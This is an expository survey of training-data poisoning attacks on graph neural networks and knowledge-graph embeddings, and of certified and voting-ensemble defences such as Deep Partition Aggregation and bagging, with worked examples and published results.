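# Certified and ensemble defences against training-data poisoning of graph and embedding models

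## Graph models, embeddings, poisoning and certificates

In data poisoning, an attacker alters a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes wrong predictions. An ensemble defence limits the damage by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their votes, so that a few bad records affect only a few votes. A certified defence provides a proof that a given prediction would stay the same under any tampering up to a stated amount. Researchers developed most of these methods for images and only later turned to graphs, whose records are links between things, although outsiders can edit many graphs. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023) name publicly available graphs and graphs extracted from social media sites as realistic targets in *Poisoning × Evasion*.

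### Knowledge-graph embeddings

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), for example (Marie Curie, livedIn, Paris). Question-answering and recommendation systems use these graphs, which are usually incomplete. A knowledge-graph embedding is one way to fill in the missing facts. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, by Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, describes it as a model that learns a vector for every entity and relation, with a scoring function that should rate triples in the graph above triples outside it.

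Bordes, Usunier and colleagues proposed one of the simplest scoring functions, TransE, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. Adding the relation's vector to the head's vector should give a point near the tail's vector. The score is the negative of the distance between that point and the tail's vector, −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with Marie Curie at (1, 0) and livedIn equal to (0, 2). Their sum is (1, 2), and four candidate tails score as follows.

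| Candidate tail | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 2.3) | −0.3 |
| Warsaw | (1.3, 2.4) | −0.5 |
| London | (2, 2) | −1.0 |
| Radium | (4, 6) | −5.0 |

Link prediction completes a query such as (Marie Curie, livedIn, ?) by scoring every entity and sorting the results. If the test triple is (Marie Curie, livedIn, Warsaw), which was absent from the training data, a model might rank Warsaw second, behind Paris. Paris is also a correct answer, so counting it against the model would be unfair. Evaluators therefore use a filtered ranking, which Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026) set out formally in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*. They remove every other answer that appears in the training, validation or test data before computing the rank. Removing Paris gives Warsaw a filtered rank of 1.

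Each test triple yields two queries, one for its tail and one for its head, and two common measures summarise the resulting ranks in a single number. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank. Hits@k is the share of queries whose right answer ranks in the top k. For three queries with ranks 1, 2 and 10, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53, while Hits@1 is one third and Hits@10 is 1. The difference matters when measuring an attack, because moving a right answer from first place to second lowers its reciprocal rank by 0.5 but leaves Hits@10 unchanged. A drop from tenth to eleventh lowers the reciprocal rank by only 0.009, but the query no longer counts towards Hits@10.

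On real data, Hits@10 and MRR can give very different pictures of how two models compare. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, compared TransE with their own model, DistMult, on WordNet, a graph of English word meanings. Hits@10 was 90.9% for TransE and 94.2% for DistMult, but MRR was 0.38 and 0.83, so TransE can have put the right answer first in at most 38% of cases. DistMult multiplies the three vectors component by component and adds up the products. With **h** = (1, 2), **r** = (3, 1) and **t** = (2, 0), the score is 6 + 0 = 6, and swapping head and tail leaves it unchanged. DistMult therefore cannot distinguish (Marie Curie, bornIn, Warsaw) from (Warsaw, bornIn, Marie Curie). Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but DistMult still beat TransE on all their datasets.

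Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* that scores are also not comparable between graphs of different sizes. The Nations benchmark has only 14 entities, so a random ordering would put the right one in the top ten about 71% of the time. For FB15k-237, another standard benchmark, which has 14,541 entities, the figure is below 0.1%.

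An attacker can influence an embedding model through its training data. Yang and colleagues' training procedure treats every triple in the data as true, creates false triples by replacing the head or tail with another entity, and adjusts the vectors until true triples outscore false ones by a margin. A replacement counts as false only if the resulting triple is absent from the data. A planted triple therefore affects the vectors exactly as a genuine fact does, while a deleted triple no longer counts as true and can be used as a false example.

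If someone plants (Marie Curie, livedIn, London) and retraining moves London from (2, 2) to (1.1, 2), London's score rises to −0.1, it overtakes Warsaw, and Warsaw's reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5. The evaluator must filter with the clean data, because filtering with the poisoned data would remove London as a known answer and hide the damage. There is often little genuine data to counteract a planted triple. For example, WN18RR, a benchmark drawn from WordNet, has 86,835 training triples for 40,943 entities, so an average entity appears in only about four.

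### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph whose nodes have features, such as the words in a scientific paper, and combines those features along the edges. In one step of message passing, the network averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to get the node's new vector. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which uses a weighted average. A message between nodes u and v has weight 1/√(d_u·d_v), where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one, so messages from nodes with many neighbours count for less.

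The mechanism can be illustrated with a model that averages a paper's feature vector with those of its neighbours at each step. Suppose the two features are the shares of biology and physics vocabulary, and a paper with (0.4, 0.6) has citation links to two pure biology papers, each (1, 0). After one step its vector is (0.8, 0.2), so a classifier that picks the larger component labels it biology, even though its own text has more physics vocabulary. If an attacker adds links to two pure physics papers, the average over all five becomes (0.48, 0.52) and the label changes to physics. A second step of message passing would include the neighbours' neighbours, giving the attacker more places to add a link.

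Kipf and Welling tested on Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 papers and 5,429 links in which each paper belongs to one of seven classes. They trained with the labels of 20 papers per class, which is 140 labels or 5.2% of the nodes, and the task is to infer the rest from the text and the links. On PubMed, a larger citation graph, 20 labels per class gives only 60 labelled papers out of 19,717. The graph is valuable when labels are this scarce, because label information has to travel along edges to reach most nodes. Scarcity also makes single records influential, since changing one training label on Cora corrupts a twentieth of the labels for that class.

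### Poisoning and evasion

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model at prediction time, while a poisoning attack changes the data before training. Erdogan and colleagues write both as optimisation problems over a set of permitted altered graphs. In evasion, the attacker looks for the altered graph on which a fixed model, with weights θ, performs worst. In poisoning, the attacker looks for the altered graph that does the most harm once the victim has trained on it, so θ depends on the attacker's choice and evaluating each candidate attack requires a training run.

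This nesting makes poisoning hard to analyse. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) note in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that even the simplest two-level problems, in which both levels are linear, are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They use the term backdoor attack for an attack that alters both the training data and the test input.

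Image classifiers are trained and tested on separate images, but a model on Cora is trained and tested on the same graph. It trains on all 2,708 nodes and all the links, with most labels hidden, and then predicts the hidden labels. This is called transductive learning. A planted edge can distort the learned weights during training and also carry a misleading message to a test node at prediction time. In inductive learning, the test nodes join the graph only after training.

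The difference appears in attacks by Erdogan and colleagues, in which the number of edges changed was at most 5% of the graph's total. A GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 0.78 to 0.46 in the transductive setting, but only from 0.75 to 0.68 in the inductive one. Some of the transductive damage is probably evasion rather than poisoning. The comparison does not show how much, because an inductive poisoner, who acts before the test nodes arrive, also cannot attach edges to them.

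The overlap also causes problems for research on evasion. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, prove that if the test nodes are already present during training, a defender can achieve perfect robustness simply by storing the clean graph and substituting it for any altered version. Good robustness figures in that setting may therefore come from memorisation. This method doesn't work against poisoning because the defender never had a clean copy to store.

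The boundary is sharper for embeddings such as TransE and DistMult. These models answer queries using only the stored vectors, so editing the graph after training has no effect until someone retrains the model. An attacker who can edit facts but not vectors therefore has to poison the training data.

### Certificates and certified accuracy

Researchers usually test a defence by running known attacks against it and reporting the remaining accuracy. This gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it further. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, give this as the reason for wanting proofs. They cite Koh and colleagues, who defeated filters for poisoned data with attacks designed against those filters, and Mujkanovic and colleagues, who did the same with graph defences. Even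 without a new attack, a good result on one dataset can mislead. In the experiments of Erdogan and colleagues, R-GCN, a network included as a possible defence, kept its full 0.74 accuracy on Cora after poisoning but dropped from 0.77 to 0.42 on PubMed under the same 5% budget.

A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated budget. The budget is the number of changes permitted, and it has to define what counts as one change. In their 2026 paper, Gosch and colleagues count each inserted or deleted edge as one change, each flipped label as one, and rerouting an edge as two (a deletion and an insertion). The proof covers only the changes the budget allows, so a certificate for edges gives no guarantee against an attacker who rewrites node features.

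The citation example above is small enough to certify by hand, provided the classifier stays fixed. Deleting one of the paper's two links leaves (0.7, 0.3), and the worst single insertion, a link to a pure physics paper, gives (0.6, 0.4). Links elsewhere in the graph have no effect after only one step. The prediction therefore stays biology under every possible attack of size one, but an attack of size two can change it. This is a certificate against evasion. A certificate against poisoning must hold for whatever model retraining on the altered data would produce, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid computing that model. Some certificates are deterministic, and others hold only with high probability.

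A certified prediction can still be wrong. A model that labelled every paper "biology", whatever its training data, would have perfect certificates but be useless. Studies therefore report both clean accuracy, which is accuracy without poisoning, and certified accuracy, which is the share of test cases that are correct and certified at a given budget. Certified accuracy equals clean accuracy at a budget of zero and never rises as the budget grows.

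In a hypothetical test set of ten nodes, a model gets eight right. The largest budgets at which those eight can be certified are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 8 and 8 edge changes. A structure-free baseline, which ignores edges and uses only each node's own features, gets six of the ten right.

| Budget (edge changes) | Certified accuracy | Structure-free baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
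| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 30% | 60% |
| 6 | 20% | 60% |
| 9 | 0% | 60% |

The 50% at budget 2 is a lower bound, because five nodes would keep their correct predictions whichever two edges the attacker changed. The other three correct predictions might also survive, and a single attack has to spread its two changes over all the nodes it wants to flip, so real accuracy after an attack may be much higher than 50%. Similarly, 0% at budget 9 means only that no correct prediction can be proven to survive nine changes. Gosch and colleagues plot an ordinary GCN, trained without any certified defence, in the same way, with about 79% at budget zero on Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, and no certified accuracy at any higher budget.

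In a well-known example of a strong curve for images, a voting ensemble of 1,000 models has a certified accuracy of 50% at 392 label flips on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 training images. This means that for half of the test photographs, the prediction is correct and changing any 392 training labels (0.8% of the total) would not alter it.

For attacks on edges, the baseline column matters as much as the curve. Planted edges cannot affect a model that ignores edges, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at any budget, with no proof technique needed. In the example, the certified GNN is useful at budgets 0 and 1. From budget 2 onwards, its certificate is vacuous because the baseline guarantees higher accuracy, and the 2026 study omits that part of the curve from its plots. A model that ignores edges still learns from labels, so it has no such automatic guarantee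 against flipped labels.

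## Deciding what the attacker may change

A certificate holds only within a stated budget, so a defender has to set the budget before choosing a defence. *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022) describes an attacker by goal (the prediction the attacker wants to change), knowledge (what the attacker can find out about the model) and capability (the edits the attacker can make). The success of an attack depends on all three, but a certificate depends only on capability, because it covers every edit within the budget, including edits by someone with a full copy of the model.

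The right unit for the attacker's budget depends on how outsiders can change the data. Bhardwaj opens with a system that detects money laundering in a graph of bank accounts, owners and transactions. Launderers can falsify their own details and transactions but not other people's, so it makes sense to count entities. On a public wiki, where anyone can change any fact, counting triples makes more sense. If a graph combines data from several suppliers and one of them might be dishonest, the unit should be a whole data source.

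### One act of vandalism in different units

Suppose software extracts triples from an encyclopedia, and a vandal edits the entry on Marie Curie. The vandal changes her birthplace from Warsaw to London, deletes two of her prizes and adds a false employer. The vandal also changes the entry's category, which a node classifier uses as a training label, from "scientist" to "footballer".

| Unit | Count for this event | What a budget of one allows |
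|---|---|---|
| Triple added | 2 | One new fact |
| Triple deleted | 3 | The loss of one fact |
| Triple added or deleted | 5 | One new fact or one lost fact |
| Triple replaced | 1, with three changes left over | A new head, relation or tail in one fact |
| Entity | 1 | Any change to the facts about one entity |
| Label | 1 | One wrong category |
| Data source | 1 | Any change to anything taken from the encyclopedia |

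The new birthplace is one replacement, or one deletion plus one addition. The lost prizes are deletions and the false employer is an addition, so a certificate for replacements alone does not cover this event, however large its budget. A certificate for any five additions or deletions covers all the triples but not the label. It also covers any two replacements, since each is one deletion plus one addition. A certificate for two replacements does not cover even a single deletion.

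Counting entities also requires a rule for which ones count. If the attacker controls certain entities and may change any triple that mentions them, controlling one entity is enough for this event. If the budget instead limits how many entities may gain or lose a triple, the count is six, because the event also affects Warsaw, London, the two prizes and the employer.

An attacker who controls only a few entities or data sources can still be powerful. Controlling one average entity allows roughly nine times as many deletions in FB15k-237 as in the sparser WN18RR, and unlimited additions in both. One data source may hold most of a graph. In a voting ensemble, the unit used to count changes also affects how many base models a single change can alter.

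### Targeted attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the model's answer on a chosen fact, while in an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy over all test facts. A per-prediction certificate applies directly to targeted attacks because it guarantees that the chosen answer will not change if the attacker's edits stay within the certified budget. For untargeted attacks, the relevant measure is certified accuracy, a conservative lower bound on accuracy under attack.

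Two groups published targeted attacks on knowledge-graph embeddings in 2019, and each described its work as the first of its kind. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tried to lower the ranks of 100 test facts. They assumed an attacker who knows the learned vectors and can make a few edits per target. They tested on FB15k, taken from the public database Freebase, and WN18, an earlier version of WN18RR. One chosen deletion per target cut TransE's MRR on WN18 from 0.39 to 0.11, while a random deletion lowered it only to 0.36. The MRR of RESCAL, a more flexible relative of DistMult, fell from 0.41 to 0.02.

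Zhang and colleagues also tested edits that avoid the target's own entities and act through neighbouring ones. Someone checking only the facts about the target would miss these edits, but they had weaker effects than direct edits, despite larger budgets. With five deletions per target on WN18, TransE's MRR fell only to 0.35.

*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) allowed the attacker to add one false fact per target. It tested the attack against DistMult and ConvE, an embedding model that contains a small neural network, on WN18 and on YAGO3-10, a graph with about 123,000 entities. In its best-known result, the attack lowered DistMult's Hits@1 on YAGO3-10 by 50.7 percentage points. That figure comes from 100 facts that the model had ranked first by the narrowest margins, and random false facts lowered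 Hits@1 by 12.4 points on the same set. Over the whole test set, Hits@1 fell from 37.0% to 26.9% under attack and to 34.9% with random additions.

Both groups estimated the effect of each candidate edit instead of retraining the model to measure it. On two small graphs, the estimates by Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked candidate edits in nearly the same order as actual retraining did, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. The slowest attack by Zhang and colleagues took about 14 seconds per target on a laptop. Defenders therefore can't rely on the computation that retraining requires to deter attackers.

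*Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) relies on the same kind of estimate. A training triple's influence on a prediction is how much the prediction would change if the triple were absent. The paper assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the model and may make one edit per target, restricted to triples that share an entity with the target. Deleting the triple with the highest estimated influence cut DistMult's MRR on 100 WN18RR targets from 1.00 to 0.25, and ConvE's to 0.17. On three of the four models, but not on ConvE, simple measures of similarity between triples worked about as well as estimates that needed much more computation.

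A companion paper, *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021), considers an attacker who can only add triples. The attacks make a wrong answer look more plausible, so that it outranks the right one. They exploit regularities that embedding models learn, such as symmetry, where a relation that holds in one direction also holds in the other. Symmetry-based additions cut DistMult's MRR on WN18RR from 0.90 to 0.57, and were the most damaging of the pattern-based attacks on all four models tested and on both graphs.

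| Attack | Model and graph | Edits per target | Clean MRR | After attack | After random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, deletion | TransE, WN18 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Zhang and colleagues, deletion | TransE, FB15k | 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Zhang and colleagues, addition | TransE, WN18 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues, addition, all test facts | DistMult, YAGO3-10 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
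| Bhardwaj and colleagues, deletion by influence | DistMult, WN18RR | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, deletion by influence | DistMult, FB15k-237 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, addition by influence | DistMult, WN18RR | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, addition by symmetry | DistMult, WN18RR | up to 2 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

The clean MRR in the influence study is 1.00 because the team chose only targets that the clean model ranked first. On FB15k-237, deleting one triple per target at random from anywhere in the graph still lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.68. This removed at most 100 of 272,115 triples, and few of those can have been related to the targets. The more likely explanation is that the clean model ranked some targets first partly by luck, and any retrained model would have ranked them lower. If so, the attack's own effect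 is closer to the drop from 0.68 to 0.56 than to the full drop from 1.00 to 0.56. On WN18RR, the same control gives 0.97, so nearly all of the drop to 0.25 is due to the attack.

Zhang et al. and Bhardwaj et al. both attribute the greater damage on the WordNet graphs to sparsity. When only a few triples support an answer, deleting one removes much of the evidence, so a budget of one deletion is a serious threat on WN18RR and a much milder one on FB15k-237. The influence study ends with a call for robustness certificates and for ensembles trained on subsets of the data.

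Budgets per target can also add up to a large total. The symmetry attack on DistMult allowed up to two added triples for each of 1,315 targets on WN18RR, and the researchers added them all before retraining. That is as many as 2,630 triples, about 3% of the training data. A certificate for two additions would not apply to any of these targets, because the training data had changed by far more than that. Any comparison between a published attack and a certificate has to use the total number of changes.

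### Untargeted attacks

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, argue that targeted attacks are often impractical because an attacker rarely knows which queries users will make. This is a fair point about recommendation systems, but a money launderer knows which link to hide. The attacker in their paper sees the training graph but not the model or the test facts, and uses logical rules learned from the graph to choose which triples to delete or add.

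An attacker allowed to delete 10% of the training triples in WN18RR, or about 8,700, lowered DistMult's Hits@10 from 52.9% to 44.9%. Deleting the same number at random lowered it to 48.3%, so more than half of the loss came from how many triples were deleted rather than which ones. The choice of triples mattered more for RNNLogic, a model that itself reasons with logical rules. Its Hits@10 fell from 52.5% to 36.3% under attack and to 46.6% with random deletions.

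Zhao and colleagues also adapted two of the influence-based attacks to the untargeted setting, using random training triples as stand-in targets. On WN18RR, the adapted deletions did less damage than random deletions on all but one model, so an attack that is highly effective against chosen facts may be a poor way to lower overall accuracy. When the team used its rules to add triples to WN18RR, DistMult's MRR fell by 38% but its Hits@10 fell by only 10%.

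Researchers at Paderborn University published two studies in 2026 on which triples matter most to a model's overall accuracy. One of them, *When Confidence Turns Against You* by Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, assumes an attacker who can see a model's plausibility scores but not its vectors. The researchers sorted the training triples by score into ten equal bands and attacked each band separately. The budget was 2%, 4% or 6% of the training triples, and each edit replaced the head, relation or tail of a triple with a random alternative already in the graph. They tested eight models on five graphs and repeated every setting with six random seeds.

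At a 6% budget on WN18RR, DistMult's MRR fell by 13.5% in the worst band and by 12.2% with triples chosen at random from the whole graph. The largest fall was 44.5%, for DualE on the same graph, where random edits caused a 30.9% fall. The worst band did more damage than random edits in 115 of the 120 combinations of model, graph and budget, but this comparison favours the attack because Memariani and colleagues report only the most damaging of ten bands. The maximum of ten noisy averages would usually exceed a single random result even if scores carried no information.

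The location of the damaging bands is better evidence that scores help an attacker. On the three denser graphs, the statistically significant drops were mostly in the upper half of the score range, though less often in the top band. On the two sparse graphs, they were more often in the lower half. Memariani and colleagues suggest that in a dense graph the highest-scoring facts are supported by many others, while in a sparse graph even a low-scoring fact may be one of the few that mention an entity.

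An attacker can damage predictions for chosen facts much more easily than overall accuracy. On WN18RR, about 100 deletions cut DistMult's MRR on 100 targets by 75%, whereas about 5,200 replacements, or 10,400 additions and deletions, cut its MRR over the whole test set by 13.5%. A certificate for a few dozen triples could help a defender protect particular answers, but it gives no guarantee against the thousands of changes used in the untargeted experiments on the larger graphs.

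### Separation margins

A raw score is an imperfect guide to a triple's importance, partly because different relations produce scores on different scales. In the other Paderborn study, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, compared each training triple only with rival answers to the same query. For a triple (h, r, t) with score φ(h, r, t), they define the separation margin as

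Sep(h, r, t) = φ(h, r, t) − b(h, r),

where b(h, r) is the 99th percentile of the scores of all tails that the training data do not list for that head and relation. A positive margin means that the model ranks the fact above nearly all its rivals.

In the TransE example, (Marie Curie, livedIn, Paris) scored −0.3. If 99% of the entities not listed as her homes score below −0.8, the margin is −0.3 − (−0.8) = 0.5. Another listed home with a score of −1.0 would have a margin of −0.2, which means the model has not learned that fact well enough to separate it from the highest-scoring unlisted entities.

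Memariani and colleagues tested deletions and additions separately on six models and seven graphs, with budgets from 2% to 10% of the training triples. The most damaging deletions usually removed triples from the middle of the margin range. The researchers' explanation is that a model has barely learned the low-margin triples, so losing them changes little, while other triples tend to support the high-margin ones. Triples in the middle affect the rankings but have less support. The most damaging additions were usually false triples with low margins, which conflict with what the model has learned from the rest of the graph.

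Deletions generally did more harm than additions. On UMLS, a dense graph of 135 biomedical concepts, the worst 10% deletion cut DistMult's MRR by 24.7% and the worst 10% addition by 7.3%. A defender who can prevent deletions, for example by archiving old versions, might therefore block the more harmful type of change. That would not help against the symmetry attack, which uses only additions.

Individual figures from this study should be treated with caution. For the Keci model on FB15k-237, the largest drop was 23.7% at a deletion budget of 6%, 12.3% at 8% and 60.9% at 10%. More deletions should not do less harm, so some of this variation probably comes from chance differences between training runs. The study ran 5,082 experiments, one per configuration, and each reported figure comes from the strongest of six selection strategies.

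The patterns were broadly similar when the team chose edits using the average rankings of several substitute models instead of the target model's scores. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target model, and hiding its scores would be a weak defence.

### Edits that improve predictions

Some edits designed or tested as attacks made models more accurate. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried additions based on composition, where two relations in a row imply a third, as "born in" and "located in" imply a country of birth. These additions were supposed to lower the ranks of TransE's targets on WN18RR, but MRR rose from 0.36 to 0.53 and Hits@1 from 0.03 to 0.27. The wrong answers that the attack was meant to promote also rose in rank. The authors think the added pattern, which WN18RR lacks, helped TransE on all triples, including the targets.

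Deletions can also improve a model's performance. After Zhao and colleagues removed a random 10% of WN18RR, the MRR of NCRL, another rule-based model, rose from 0.235 to 0.267.

The most systematic evidence comes from the margin study, in which Memariani and colleagues added absent triples that the model already ranked above most alternatives. Accuracy often improved. When candidates were chosen using the model's own scores, the largest gain was 18.2%, for a variant of TransE on the 14-entity Nations graph. Candidates chosen using the substitute models raised the MRR of ComplEx, an extension of DistMult that distinguishes head from tail, by as much as 24.7% on WN18RR. Some of these additions were probably true facts that the graph lacked. But no strategy that used the model's own scores improved Keci on WN18RR at any budget.

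High influence means only that an edit changes a prediction a great deal, in either direction. Certificates rule out changes in both directions, so if a certified answer is wrong, adding missing facts and retraining will not correct it until the additions exceed the budget.

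## Splitting the training data and voting

One planted record can shift every weight in a model, and the only sure way to measure the shift is to retrain. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this problem by training many models and letting each record affect only one of them. Its guarantee comes from counting the models the attacker has not reached, so it holds however badly the others are damaged.

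### Deep Partition Aggregation

The defender chooses a number of partitions k and a hash function h, a fixed rule that turns any training item into a whole number. An item t goes into the partition numbered h(t) mod k, the remainder after dividing h(t) by k. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With k = 50, an image whose pixels sum to 10,007 goes into partition 7.

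The defender then trains one base model on each partition alone. To classify a new input, the defender has every base model predict a class and picks the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, the defender picks the lowest-numbered of the tied classes.

The guarantee holds only if each item's partition depends on that item alone. Assigning items by their position in a file would break this rule, because deleting the first item would change the position of all the others. Training also has to be deterministic, so that the same partition always produces the same model. Neural networks normally start from random weights and are trained on examples in random order, so Levine and Feizi sort each partition and fix the random seed in advance.

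Any quantity computed from the whole dataset can also break the separation between partitions. Levine and Feizi borrowed training code that rescaled images using constants computed from the full training set, which would have let one poisoned image slightly alter the input to all k models. They recomputed the constants for each partition.

### The certificate and its proof

Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ the number for a rival class c′. The term 1[c′ < c] equals 1 if the rival has the lower number, and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise. The prediction cannot change if the attacker inserts or deletes at most r training items, where

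r ≤ ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the right-hand side is the robust margin. The proof has four steps.

1. Inserting or deleting an item changes the contents of one partition, because no other item moves. So r changes alter at most r partitions.
2. All other partitions are exactly as before. Deterministic training turns them into the same models, which cast the same votes.
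3. At worst, every altered model switches its vote from c to the same rival c′. Class c then has at least n_c − r votes, and c′ has at most n_c′ + r.
4. Class c still wins if n_c − r ≥ n_c′ + r + 1[c′ < c], which rearranges to 2r ≤ n_c − n_c′ − 1[c′ < c]. Requiring this for every rival gives the formula.

Suppose k = 50 and classes 0, 1 and 2 receive 14, 30 and 6 votes. Class 1 wins. Class 0 would win a tie, so its 14 votes count as 15, and the margin is ⌊(30 − 15)/2⌋ = 7.

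| Models switched from class 1 to class 0 | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 30 | 6 | Class 1 |
| 7 | 21 | 23 | 6 | Class 1 |
| 8 | 22 | 22 | 6 | Class 0, on the tie-break |

If the 14 votes had gone to class 2 and the 6 to class 0, class 1 would win the tie at 22 and the margin would be 8.

An attacker needs at least eight changes here. Eight are enough only if each change falls in a different partition whose model votes for class 1 and flips that model's vote on its own. The attacker can meet the first condition by choosing items with suitable hash values. The second may be much harder to meet when a partition holds a thousand other items, but the certificate does not account for that difficulty.

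Replacing an item counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different partitions. A margin of 7 therefore covers three replaced items.

The proof does not depend on how the base models work, so the method suits any learner that can run deterministically. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies it to models that generate text and gives a version of the guarantee that covers many predictions at once.

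### Choosing the number of partitions

Even a unanimous vote has a margin of at most k/2, since switching half the models produces a tie. With k = 50, the largest margin is 25 for class 0 and 24 for any other class. Certifying 100 changes requires at least 200 partitions, but each base model then trains on only 1/200 of the data.

Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

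| Dataset | k | Images per model (average) | Average accuracy of one base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
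| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

These were among the first certificates against arbitrary insertions and deletions. On MNIST, 3,000 models that are each right about half the time are right 93% of the time when they vote. Their wrong votes are spread over the nine other digits, so the correct digit usually still gets the most votes. Photographs are harder than digits to learn from a few examples. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack, so fewer than half can be certified, however small the poisoning budget.

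The best k depends on how large an attack the defender expects. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) later measured DPA on CIFAR-10. Against 10 changes, DPA certified 46.4% of test images with k = 50 and 44.3% with k = 250. Against 20 changes, it certified 19.4% and 34.0%. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which tested DPA on the larger ImageNet64×64 dataset, suggests estimating the largest usable k by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples a model needs to learn the task. If 50 images are enough to learn digits reasonably well, 60,000 images can be split among 1,200 models.

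The k/2 ceiling can make an ensemble look much more fragile than it is. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) gives an example from untargeted attacks on MNIST, where an improved form of DPA with k = 1,200 has a certified accuracy of 0% at 600 poisoned images, or 1% of the data. Yet the strongest known untargeted attack, using 3% of the data, lowered the accuracy of an undefended network only from over 99% to about 90%. Some of this gap reflects the limits of known attacks, but most of it probably comes from the certificate's worst-case counting.

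If a defender can trust part of the data, splitting it reduces the base models' accuracy much less. The well-known certificate for 392 label flips on CIFAR-10 comes from a variant of DPA for attackers who can change labels but not images. Each of its 1,000 models has only about 50 labels, but they all share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. The average base model reaches 75.8% accuracy instead of 23.2%, and the vote 89.0% instead of 44.5%. This variant also assigns each image to a partition without using its label, so a flipped label alters one partition and counts as one change.

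Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case of one label per base model on the task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. They grouped the 13,007 training images into two clusters without using labels, then gave each of 13,007 base models a single label to identify which cluster was which digit. The models therefore learned nearly everything from the unlabelled images. The vote was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certifiably safe against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of all labels.

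*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows that a few partitions can give stronger guarantees than many, even for large poisoning budgets, when the certificate also uses information from inside robust base models.

### Random subsets

Bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating) is an older ensemble method in which each model trains on a random sample of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) derived a certificate for it in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, around the time DPA appeared.

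Each model trains on s items drawn at random, with replacement, from the n items in the training set. A modified item may appear in several samples or in none. If the attacker modifies r items, a sample contains none of them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. On MNIST, with s = 100 and 100 modified images, this is about 85%, so about 15% of samples contain a modified image. In the worst case, all the models trained on those samples switch their votes from the winner to the runner-up. The prediction then stays the same only if the winner's original lead exceeds about 31 percentage points, twice the share of affected models.

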